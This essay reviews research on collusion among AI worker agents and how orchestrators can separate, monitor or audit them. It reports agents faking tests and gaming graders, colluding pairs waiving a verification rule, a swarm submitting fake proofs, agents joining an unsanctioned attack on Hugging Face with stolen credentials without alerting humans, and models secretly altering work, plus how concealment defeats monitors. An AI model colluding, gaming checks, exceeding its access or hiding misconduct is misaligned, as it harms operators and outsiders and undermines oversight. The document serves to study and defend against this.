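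Gross, Leib and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when people can choose whether to keep their partner in *Ethical Free Riding*. Their 372 participants played 30 rounds of a similar game. The die rolls appeared on a screen, so the researchers knew who had lied, and the profits from lying came out of a donation to charity. After every three rounds, some participants could ask for a new partner, some had to keep the same one and some had to switch.

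Liars sought each other out. When both members of a pair had lied, they asked to switch only 3.5% of the time. But most honest people didn't look for honest partners. An honest first player asked to leave 46% of the time if the second player had matched none of the last three numbers, but only 11% of the time if the second player had matched all three, which happens by chance less than once in 200 tries. Only about one participant in ten was honest and preferred honest partners.

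If agent B's faked test gets both B and its partner A a pass, A may prefer to stay with B while doing its own work honestly. This is a problem for the case for partner choice, which assumes that A wants to leave because B's cheating hurts A.

| | Free to switch | Had to stay | Had to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both were honest | 14.5% | 4.6% | 9.9% |
| Lies that earned the maximum | 31% | 38% | 9% |
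| Gain from lying, per pair and three rounds | €10.79 | €12.08 | €10.23 |

Making people switch partners left liars little time to coordinate, so few of their lies earned the maximum. But there were also fewer honest pairs than under free choice, and the total gain from lying was about the same. The differences in the bottom row could easily be due to chance, and only 26 pairs had to stay together, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The results still give an orchestrator some reason not to pair the same two workers permanently.

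### Rotating officials

Rotation worked much better in an experiment on bribery. In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in areas vulnerable to corruption, and *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested whether this was likely to help. One player acted as a firm and the other as a public official. The firm could send the official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, for a fee of 2, and the official received three times the amount sent.

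The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave each player 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the room. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing.

If the firm sends 6 talers and the official returns the favor, both end up with 48 talers instead of 36. If the official takes the bribe but decides honestly, the official gets 54. That is 6 talers more than returning the favor would bring, but the official then loses 12 in every later round in which the firm would have paid again. An official therefore has a reason to return the favor if they expect to keep meeting the same firm, but otherwise earns more by cheating it.

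Firms in fixed pairs offered an average of 2.93 talers a round, and their officials made the corrupt decision 43.3% of the time. When the pairs changed at random every round, offers fell to 1.65 talers and corrupt decisions to 14.3%. Officials who had received an offer were also less likely to reciprocate. The figures for fixed pairs come from an earlier experiment with the same game. Abbink left out the costs of rotation, such as retraining. The journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), reaches the same conclusion. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports that officials in both countries reciprocated fewer bribes when they played with strangers.

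The two games probably gave different results because only the bribery game requires trust. In the dice game, the second player gains immediately by matching, so two strangers can collude in their first round. In the bribery game, the official has to give something up and hope for more bribes later, and rotation removes that hope.

Rotating reviewers should reduce collusion if agent A approves agent B's fake today because B will approve A's tomorrow, but it may do very little if both get credit as soon as the fake passes.

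An orchestrator could also pick reviewers partly at random. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) describes such a method, which Jecmen and colleagues proposed for academic peer review. It caps the probability that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. With a cap of 20%, a reviewer who has promised to approve a friend's paper gets it at most one time in five. Two people who have promised to approve each other's papers are both assigned them at most 4% of the time, if the draws are independent. The method lowers the quality of the match between reviewers and papers by 5% to 15%.

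### Can language models find accomplices?

Language models seem willing to collude but not always good at choosing a partner. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in a four-player game either a secret communication channel or secret hints. They told the agents that this would be unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to name a partner, and the partner could refuse.

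Ten of the twelve models accepted the offer at least 98% of the time. But when offered hints, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 named Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner 97% and 95% of the time, respectively. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempts and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance. Open-weight models that accepted the offer always named a willing partner.

Each offer was independent, so these agents could not learn from a refusal. An agent that could keep trying would probably soon find an accomplice. Claude's refusals depended on the wording. When the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints about half the time. If nearly every model will collude when asked, stopping agents from choosing their partners won't achieve much, because an assigned partner will collude as readily as a chosen one.

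### Pairs that waive a rule

The most direct evidence on separating AI agents comes from *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), which uses a game designed by Shi and colleagues. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check whether a piece of code does what its description says. They then exchange evidence, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log of tool calls.

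No agent can satisfy this rule, because the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters. The only permitted verdict is therefore to reject. But an agent earns 10 points for a verdict that correctly reflects whether its partner did the task properly, and accepting usually earns more than rejecting. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept, and treats collusion as established after two such episodes.

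At that point Cahyono saved everything the two agents remembered. He then ran many continuations from the saved history, each with one thing changed, such as a reward that stops or a partner that forgets everything. Because the continuations share the same past, a consistent difference between them should come from the change. Cahyono saved 45 histories, 15 each for GPT-6-Luna, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and ran 1,325 continuations and comparison runs.

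The reward was necessary to start the collusion but not to keep it going. Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. But even when every episode opened with a notice that rewards had stopped, pairs colluded in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 97% with Gemini.

Penalizing agents 10 points for each unverified acceptance, without explaining why, had no significant effect on collusion. When an audit message also named the violation, GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate fell from 83% to 19%, but DeepSeek's and Gemini's stayed above 80%.

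These rates may be too high for agents in general. Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily. In a small pilot where GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, the notice nearly ended their collusion.

### Replacing one partner

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory, so a fresh copy continued under the same name. The table shows how often both agents accepted over the next five episodes.

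| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues, same partners | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, one replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Reward stops, same partners | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, one replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, both replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once the reward had stopped, replacing one partner eliminated collusive episodes, because an episode counts as collusive only if both agents accept unverified work, and the newcomers never did. The remaining colluders still accepted it in 73% of their verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna's colluders that they had a new partner made no difference.

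One careless reviewer is enough to let bad code into the online shop. Suppose A gets used to approving B's code from a short summary, and the orchestrator then moves A to review C's code. A may miss C's mistakes too, even though C never agreed to collude.

While the reward continued, the newcomer rejected at first, then learned to accept. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. Two fresh agents colluded within five episodes in 2 of 15 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 with DeepSeek and 4 of 15 with Gemini.

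Collusion also returned when the newcomer ran a different model. Across the six combinations of different models, agents colluded in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were fresh. How quickly newcomers joined in varied by model, with DeepSeek the fastest.

Splitting up colluders can therefore increase the number of colluding pairs. Suppose an orchestrator has one colluding pair and one fresh pair, and can either leave them alone or exchange a member of each. If the colluding pair would have carried on, Cahyono's rates imply the following number of colluding pairs after five episodes:

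| | Pairs left alone | Members exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gemini | 1.27 | 1.73 |

Exchanging partners increases collusion among Gemini agents, because each colluder usually persuades its new partner to collude, but reduces it slightly among GPT-6-Luna agents. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an orchestrator shouldn't separate colluders without also changing whatever rewards them for colluding.

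### Moving a worker without its memory

An official who moves to another office remembers how bribery works. In Abbink's experiment, firms offered an official an average of 1.2 talers more if the previous official had just done them a favor than if that official had decided honestly. An orchestrator, however, can move an AI worker with all, part, or none of its memory.

Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended the collusion in all 45 histories. When the reward continued after the wipe, the agents began learning to collude again. All 15 DeepSeek pairs were colluding again within five episodes, since fresh DeepSeek agents learn to waive the rule almost immediately.

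Partial wipes were much less reliable. Deleting the agents' past messages to each other ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, roughly halved it for Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek. Deleting the reasons that came with past verdicts cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate to 26% but left the other two models' rates almost unchanged. Deleting the agents' private reflections made little difference for any of the models. An orchestrator therefore can't easily tell which part of a worker's experience to delete to remove an unwanted behavior while keeping the rest.

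Letting old memories expire might be an alternative. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped and in none of the next five. Their collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Agents with full memory kept colluding in 72% of episodes throughout.

Wiping a worker's memory also destroys useful knowledge. A would forget how the shop's code works and that B had cheated it. The orchestrator could keep the old memory for its own records without giving it to the new instance. But a wipe cannot remove a habit that the model acquired in training, because every new copy starts with it.

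### A partner from another team

A company that rotates its workers will often bring in one with a history, unlike Cahyono's newcomers, who had none. If that worker has also colluded, the result could be quite different.

Pricing programs provide the closest test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained pairs of simple learning programs to set prices for two competing firms. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the trained pairs' prices averaged 0.669. When the researchers stopped the learning and matched programs from different pairs, the average fell to 0.134, so programs that had colluded with their original partners mostly failed to collude with new ones.

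Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found the same kind of collapse. They also found that programs that keep learning can overcome it, but only after many more rounds.

Language models may not have this weakness. Each pricing program had learned to respond to one partner's particular habits. Cahyono argues that a language-model colluder has instead learned to accept a summary as enough evidence, which it can do with any partner. Colluders accepted at high rates even alongside newcomers that rejected everything, which supports this argument.

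Those rates give a rough prediction of what would happen if two colluders from different teams met after the reward had stopped. If each accepted independently at the rate seen beside a fresh partner, both would accept in about 53% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 98% with DeepSeek and 31% with Gemini. The true figures could be higher, because fresh partners' refusals seem to have made GPT-6-Luna and Gemini colluders more careful. If the prediction is right, exchanging members between two colluding teams would leave much of the collusion in place, but nobody seems to have tried it.

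It is also unclear how long an experienced honest worker would resist once the reward favors accepting unverified work. Unlike a fresh agent, it would have many reasons for rejecting such work in its memory, but these may offer little extra protection. When Cahyono took agents that had mostly rejected so far and changed the rule to allow summaries, nearly all of them accepted immediately, because they had been following the rule and hadn't formed a habit of rejecting.

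### Repairing the rule

The most effective change in Cahyono's experiment kept the same partners and did not alter their memories. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now go through, and planted faults in Bob's work. Colluding agents accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it.

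This is partly true by definition, because an agent that can read the whole log no longer breaks the rule by accepting good work. But it also shows that the colluders still took into account whether the work was right. In further tests with GPT-6-Luna, colluding agents had 60 opportunities to lie to an auditor to protect their partner and never did. They accepted wrong work that the partner had admitted might be wrong in only 2 of 27 cases.

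Cahyono's pairs were therefore much less dishonest than two workers that agree to pass each other's faked tests. They had found a sensible workaround for an impossible rule and kept using it too long. It is an open question whether agents that knowingly hide bad work would be easier or harder to separate.

How the online shop's orchestrator should respond depends on why B faked the test. If no correct code could have passed it, the orchestrator should fix the test before moving anyone, since B's replacement would have the same reason to fake it. If B faked the test to save effort, it makes more sense to change B's reviewer and start both workers with empty memories, since the test itself doesn't need fixing.

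## Do agents that cannot leave refuse or report?

If the orchestrator keeps A and B together, A can still object. The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes how people who see an organization getting worse can leave it (exit) or stay and complain (voice). People who feel loyal to the organization are slower to leave and more willing to try to repair it.

Preventing people from leaving can produce more complaints. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which kept giving poor service after trucks began to compete with them. The customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks, and losing them had little effect on the railways, which could fall back on public money. But Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when they come from people who could leave. Someone who can't leave can't threaten to, and may stop complaining once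 it is clear that nobody will act.

An AI worker has a further reason to keep quiet about a bad partner, because the partnership lasts only until the job ends and the worker's instance stops. No experiment seems to have let some agents leave their partners, prevented others from leaving, and counted each group's complaints. The best evidence comes from two incidents in 2026 in which large groups of agents cheated in front of many witnesses. No orchestrator had assigned partners in either incident, so they show how agents respond to cheating peers but not how an imposed partner changes that response.

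### A swarm that protested

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. Clark (2026) describes the study in detail in *Import AI 472*. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and according to the technology site tbreak, their prompts presented them as peers at a scientific conference. They had a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs, and they could send "bugs or grievances" to the organizers. Their instructions included a warning that the system would detect any cheating and give it no credit.

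The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted fake proofs for the remaining 34 problems. The researchers divided the agents into four groups.

| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Cheated readily | 9% |
| Hesitated or refused, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused to cheat and protested | 24% |
| Never noticed the cheating | 62% |

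Only 38 agents knew about the cheat, and 24 of them refused to use it and protested. One agent, prover-beta, warned peers privately, filed bug reports demanding disqualifications and wrote in its journal that it would stop proving theorems until integrity was restored. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the cheat worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. The Next Web points out that nobody had asked the agents to police each other.

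None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody read the complaints until the run was over, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or punish whoever had submitted it. Refusing to work with a cheater hurts only a cheater that needs the partner, and these cheaters didn't need partners. The boycott may even have helped them. Each problem locked as soon as the grader accepted a proof, so an honest agent that stopped working left the cheaters with one fewer competitor.

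Although 86 of the 100 agents never cheated, nearly half of the group's 71 accepted proofs were fake. Anderson similarly warns, based on other recent incidents, that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members.

The organizers' silence may also have encouraged cheating. One agent that gave in had worried about the warning in its instructions, then saw its peers' fake proofs accepted and decided the warning was a bluff. If someone had responded to the first complaint by removing a single fake proof, that agent might have stayed honest.

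Agents in other settings may protest less than these did. Prover-phi, one of the protesters, guessed that the organizers had planted the unsolved problems to test the agents' alignment, and agents may protest more when they suspect a test than in ordinary work. Some of the agents that gave in and cheated also sent the organizers suggestions for fixing the grader, so protesting didn't guarantee honesty. The same split between cheaters and protesters appeared in independent runs, but all the agents used the same underlying model.

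### A hierarchy that nobody imposed

The other incident is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tests and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research group METR and a member of Redwood Research, describes how the agents organized themselves.

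These agents were stuck with a bad task rather than a bad partner. OpenAI notes in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents were looking for a way to get passing scores on tasks they had judged impossible.

An agent that METR calls PHASEONE[big] became an orchestrator, though nobody had appointed it. It took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task and a smaller remaining budget. It then sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

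It also appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would help the group but probably ruin their own chance of passing. One agent agreed, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent replied that its own score was already lost and that the results would "save hundreds", and urged it to keep its promise. The first agent appears to have run the experiment, though METR couldn't confirm this.

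PHASEONE[big] had no formal power over these agents and couldn't dismiss them or lower their scores. They still did what it asked, even though this left them somewhat worse off. An orchestrator that a developer has put in charge could presumably get A to accept B, or to approve B's faked test, at least as easily.

The agents developed a practice of posting HOLD or VETO to stop each other's plans, and this sometimes worked. When one agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to data, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. But the agent that objected was probably also taking part in the attack, so its veto only limited the group's methods. Vetoes were also easy to evade. One agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

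Outright refusal was rare. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined it. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and decided to stay out. Another avoided the most destructive steps but kept using stolen credentials. A third noted that the attack was outside its task and continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

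No agent alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that had considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and some saw no way to do it, though none looked for one. Others took their concerns to the message board, treating the other agents as the proper authority.

METR had too much material to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR can't rule out that Sol misled it. The transcripts also cover only agents that used the board, not those that kept to their tasks and never found it, so the share of agents in general that would join such an attack might be far below 90%.

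Hirschman expected loyalty to make people speak up, but these agents were loyal mainly to each other. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed no free riding. All the agents on a team can therefore collude against the people who run it even when none of them defects against a partner.

### Who was listening

A report from an agent might not have changed much, because people at OpenAI had already seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using an earlier message board. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to agents using such a board, and the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the affected system offline after an outage in early July, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognize how significant the messages were. The tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI detected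 suspicious activity again on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read agents' reasoning, and it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity. If the staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In the mathematics swarm, however, the cheaters used up the remaining problems in only 27 minutes, so an alert on this schedule could have come too late.

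OpenAI's plan doesn't include a channel for agents to report through. Unlike such a channel, monitors can pick up objections an agent never sends to anyone. The agent that stayed out of the attack apparently didn't tell a human, but it wrote in its reasoning that the activity was malicious, and a monitor could treat that as a report. This works only as long as agents write their objections in their reasoning, so a channel would still be useful as a second source.

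### Why one group protested and the other didn't

The mathematics agents had a place to send complaints, and the agents on the message board apparently didn't. The two groups also ran on different models, but the most interesting difference is who the cheating hurt. In the mathematics swarm, cheaters took problems that honest agents were still working on, so the honest agents had a reason to object. On the message board, a way to fool the grader would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, and the cheating hurt outsiders.

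This is the difference between free riding and collusion. If it explains the agents' behavior, A is likely to report B when B's fake breaks A's billing code, but much less likely when the fake gets them both a passing score. A channel for complaints would then be good at exposing free riders but poor at exposing colluders. The two incidents differ in too many ways to establish this, but an experiment could do so by changing only whether the fake helps or harms the agent that sees it.

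Current models can report problems reliably when the situation is simple. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), five frontier models each worked with one teammate whose log had missing entries. The models opened the log and reported the deletion in all 180 runs. Inspecting logs was probably part of these agents' task, whereas some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident decided that reporting wasn't part of theirs.

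The same study tested whether agents refuse unsafe requests that their teammates support. In a software task, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon refused every time, even with 16 teammates in favor. Other models approved the request at the rates shown in the table.

| Model and task | 1 teammate in favor | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, software | 22% | 43% | 48% | 43% |
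| Claude Fable 5.1, software | 0% | 6% | 3% | 11% |
| GLM-5.3, hospital | 19% | 28% | 28% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, hospital | 6% | 42% | 33% | 22% |

Opus approved about twice as often with four teammates in favor as with one, and having more than four in favor made little difference. The same model never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, so an agent that won't cheat may still approve something unsafe when its teammates favor it. If A is the only worker that objects to B, A may soon stop objecting.

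Telling agents that somebody will check their work doesn't seem to make them report much more. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, agents mentioned a peer's cheating in 31% of their final reports when they were told to expect an auditor, and in 29% when they weren't. That difference could be due to chance. The model an agent ran on mattered far more. A company that wants its agents to report each other should probably consider this when choosing a model, and tell the agents plainly that reporting is part of the job.

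### A right to refuse a partner

An orchestrator could let workers refuse a partner without giving up its power to assign them. A worker would ask not to work with a particular partner and give a reason. The orchestrator could still insist, but the request, the reason and the decision would go into a log that the orchestrator can't edit. A person or separate agent outside the team would read the log and have the authority to stop the job. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement in a team of AI agents, though researchers have built several of its parts.

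*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) describes a simple way to ask a model whether it wants to leave a conversation. The model was told that it could output a particular string if it would prefer to switch to a new conversation, and that doing so wouldn't end the current one. An orchestrator could similarly ask workers which partners they would refuse, without disrupting the job. If it never granted a request, though, the threat of losing a partner would deter nobody. In the earlier example of a repeated game, the orchestrator had to grant at least five in nine requests to make defection unprofitable.

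*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes one possible way to set up reporting. Its agents can report each other in every round, with a reason, and their prompt says that reporting violations is every agent's responsibility. This instruction counters the excuse that reporting is somebody else's task. A separate judge model then decides whether the reported agent broke a norm. The judge's prompt contains the norms and the agent's recent actions but not the accusation, so a persuasive false report can't sway it.

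The log has to be outside the orchestrator's control because the orchestrator may have an incentive to hide what is in it. In the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied, a dishonest host could let its own agents' crimes through and convict innocent agents. They then required other organizations to approve each action, and required each report to include proof from records that the accused agent's organization didn't hold. With these changes, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. A company that runs every agent on its team has no rival organizations to hold the records, but it can give the log to a system that gains nothing when the job appears to succeed.

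Suppose A refuses to work with B on the online shop, saying that B faked a test, and the orchestrator insists because the deadline is close. Whoever reads the log can rerun the test. If the test was faked, they learn that B cheated and that the orchestrator went ahead after a warning. Without the log, only the workers and the orchestrator would know about the warning.

Giving agents a way to refuse openly might also prevent some damage. Anthropic has found cases where models that objected to an experiment secretly changed the work instead of refusing to do it.

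Complaints would need to have some effect before a person reads them, since cheating can spread in minutes. For example, the system could stop accepting new work as soon as three workers report the same flaw. In the mathematics swarm, where 24 agents protested, such a rule might have saved many of the 34 problems if the complaints came early enough.

### How agents could abuse it

A worker that fakes tests could use its right of refusal to find a lenient reviewer. Suppose one reviewer in five would approve B's fake tests, and the orchestrator picks a new reviewer at random each time B refuses one. With no refusals, B has a 20% chance of getting a lenient reviewer. One refusal raises this to 36%, two to 49%, and ten to 91%.

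The orchestrator could prevent this by letting workers refuse partners whose work they depend on, but not partners who check theirs. A could then refuse to build on B's code, while B would have to accept whoever reviews it. If two workers check each other's code, each could avoid its reviewer by claiming to refuse it only as a partner, so the orchestrator would need to have someone else review their code.

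Agents could also make false accusations against their rivals. In the mathematics swarm, where each problem went to whoever solved it first, an agent would have gained by getting a competitor banned. Checking the accused agent's work before acting makes this harder, but an unsuccessful accusation could still waste a rival's time if the orchestrator suspends agents during an investigation. An automatic pause is even easier to exploit, because three colluding workers could stop a job at any time. Pausing only the disputed piece of work until a check clears it would be safer.

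Some workers would refuse just to avoid hard work, so the orchestrator should keep the power to override refusals. Requiring workers to give a reason helps it decide when to override. It can easily check a claim that a partner faked a particular test, and it can put off a vague complaint that the partner is unreliable.

In a team of 1,000 agents, even rare false complaints could overwhelm the people reading them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes using agents as a source of incident reports and calls for filters to stop floods of spurious ones. One possible filter would prioritize complaints shared by several workers running on different models. Copies of one model may misread B's code in the same way, so agreement between them is weaker evidence.

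Agents might also take their complaints outside the company. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that the law has not settled who is liable when a machine wrongly discloses information outside the proper channels. A refusal log inside the company carries less legal risk, but the company can ignore it, as OpenAI's staff ignored the early signs of the message board. An outside auditor with access to the log could check whether anyone had followed up on the refusals.

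## How to tell less misbehavior from better-hidden misbehavior

Suppose a company lets its worker agents choose their partners, and its graders catch faked work in 10% of submissions. An orchestrator then takes over the assignments, and the figure falls to 4%. That could be suppression (less cheating) or concealment (less of it caught). Leaving false accusations aside for the moment,

observed rate = true rate × share detected

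If workers faked 20% of submissions at the start and the graders caught half, two very different outcomes fit the fall equally well.

| | True rate | Share detected | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| After it, with suppression | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| After it, with concealment | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Cheating could even have doubled to 40%, with the graders catching one fake in ten. Collecting more data of the same kind won't help, because a million submissions would only confirm the 4% figure. The company has to separately measure either the true rate of cheating or the share of fakes that the graders catch.

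An observed rate of zero is no more informative. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them, though nobody had hidden anything. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model acting as judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check that could fail a conversation never used those notes. An orchestrator could likewise receive a worker's complaint about B and never use it.

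### When some accusations are false

Graders also accuse honest workers, which adds a second term:

observed rate = true rate × share detected + (1 − true rate) × share of honest work accused

This allows a third explanation for the fall, which is that graders may be making fewer false accusations. Suppose workers fake 8% of submissions and graders catch half of the fakes, both before and after the change. If the graders at first also flag 6.5% of honest submissions as fake, they report a rate of about 10%. If they then stop making false accusations, they report 4%.

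False accusations matter most when cheating is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that if one item in a thousand is a violation, wrongly flagging one innocent item in a thousand makes about half of all flags false.

A company that knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the result, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

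true rate = (observed rate − share of honest work accused) / (share detected − share of honest work accused)

If graders catch 50% of fakes and wrongly flag 3% of honest work, then a flagged rate of 10% implies that about 15% of the work is fake, and a flagged rate of 4% implies about 2%.

The correction needs a checker that flags cheating runs more often than honest ones, and some checkers don't. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model given only the task, the agent's actions and the result flagged 35% of cheating runs and 62.5% of honest runs. With that checker, a rise in cheating from 20% to 40% of runs would lower the share flagged from 57% to 51.5%.

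The company also can't measure its graders' error rates once and reuse them. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a judge's error rates can depend on the work it reads, so they don't generally carry over from one agent to another. Graders that catch half of the fakes from teams whose agents chose their partners may catch fewer from assigned teams, and the company wants to measure that difference.

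### Tasks with a known answer

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by using tasks on which cheating is easy to recognize, such as Vaid's, where correct code can't pass the faulty test. Vaid still used a program to flag suspicious submissions, then had language models that were blind to each agent's condition read all of those and a random 10% of the rest. Only 78% of the flags were correct in the first experiment, but more than 99% were after Vaid revised the program.

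Other tasks include an opportunity to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gives each of 89 tasks a folder containing the solution and tests, with a note telling the agent to stay out. Software monitors whether the agent obeys. An experimenter can then compare the full list of cheats with the orchestrator's reports and calculate the share detected.

These tasks have their own faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) dropped 54 of 348 tasks with one kind of altered test and 66 of 348 with another because the alteration had broken the test file. *EvilGenie* (2025) points out that a count of passes alone misses agents that try to cheat and fail. Impossible tasks also put unusual pressure on an agent, so the cheating rates are better for comparing two ways of forming teams than for estimating how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

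### Planting fakes

A company can't replace its real work with such tasks, but it can plant known fakes in that work and count how many its graders catch. Suppose they catch 25 of 50 fakes before the orchestrator takes over and 10 of 50 afterwards. Detection has fallen from 50% to 20%, and the 95% confidence intervals (37% to 63% and 11% to 33%) don't overlap, so concealment can explain the whole fall in the observed rate of misbehavior. If the graders still catch 25 afterwards, the company should attribute the fall to suppression.

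This works only if planted fakes are about as hard to catch as real ones. The fakes should come with the same evidence as real ones, since a monitor in *Terminal Wrench* (2026) caught 82% of cheats when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only actions. Planting one fake per submission is also safer. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a Qwen model found 91% of the security flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 39% in files with nine. Somebody should also check the answer key, since *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) had to correct its own after finding that some steps broke two rules where the key listed one.

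Workers shouldn't be able to read the planted fake files, because they might copy them. These files also can't show whether a worker would report its partner. To measure that, the company has to plant a worker that cheats in front of its partner.

### Two auditors and what they both missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and counting how many of a second catch carry a mark. This is called capture–recapture. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects their inspectors missed, as Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) describe in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. If one auditor finds n₁ fakes, another finds n₂, and m of these are the same, then

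estimated number of fakes = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two auditors independently read the same 500 submissions. The first finds 50 fakes and the second finds 40, including 20 that the first also found. The first auditor found half of the second auditor's fakes, so it probably found about half of all the fakes, which would make the total about 100. Together the auditors found 70, so they probably missed about 30.

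If the first auditor is the company's usual grader, the second can separate the two explanations for the fall to 4%.

| | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both | Estimated fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| After it, with suppression | 20 | 16 | 8 | 40 |
| After it, with concealment | 20 | 40 | 8 | 100 |

The estimates are rough because the overlap is only eight. With a standard correction for small counts, the 95% intervals are about 26 to 51 with suppression and 55 to 134 with concealment.

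The formula assumes that a fake the first auditor misses is no harder for the second to find. If both tend to miss the same fakes, the estimate is too low. Suppose the orchestrator hides 50 of the 100 fakes so well that neither auditor can find them, and each auditor catches 80% of the other 50. Each finds 40, they share 32, and the formula gives 50. The orchestrator would appear to have halved the cheating when it had only hidden half of it. (If the auditors instead split the files between them, they overlap too little and the estimate is too high.)

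*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses the method to count AI agents' actions when several logs have gaps, and shows how badly it can fail. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of evidence, the state in which the agents left the system, raised this to 269. (Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs for technical faults.) Nobody can recognize a bad estimate from the estimate alone, so somebody has to examine how the evidence was collected.

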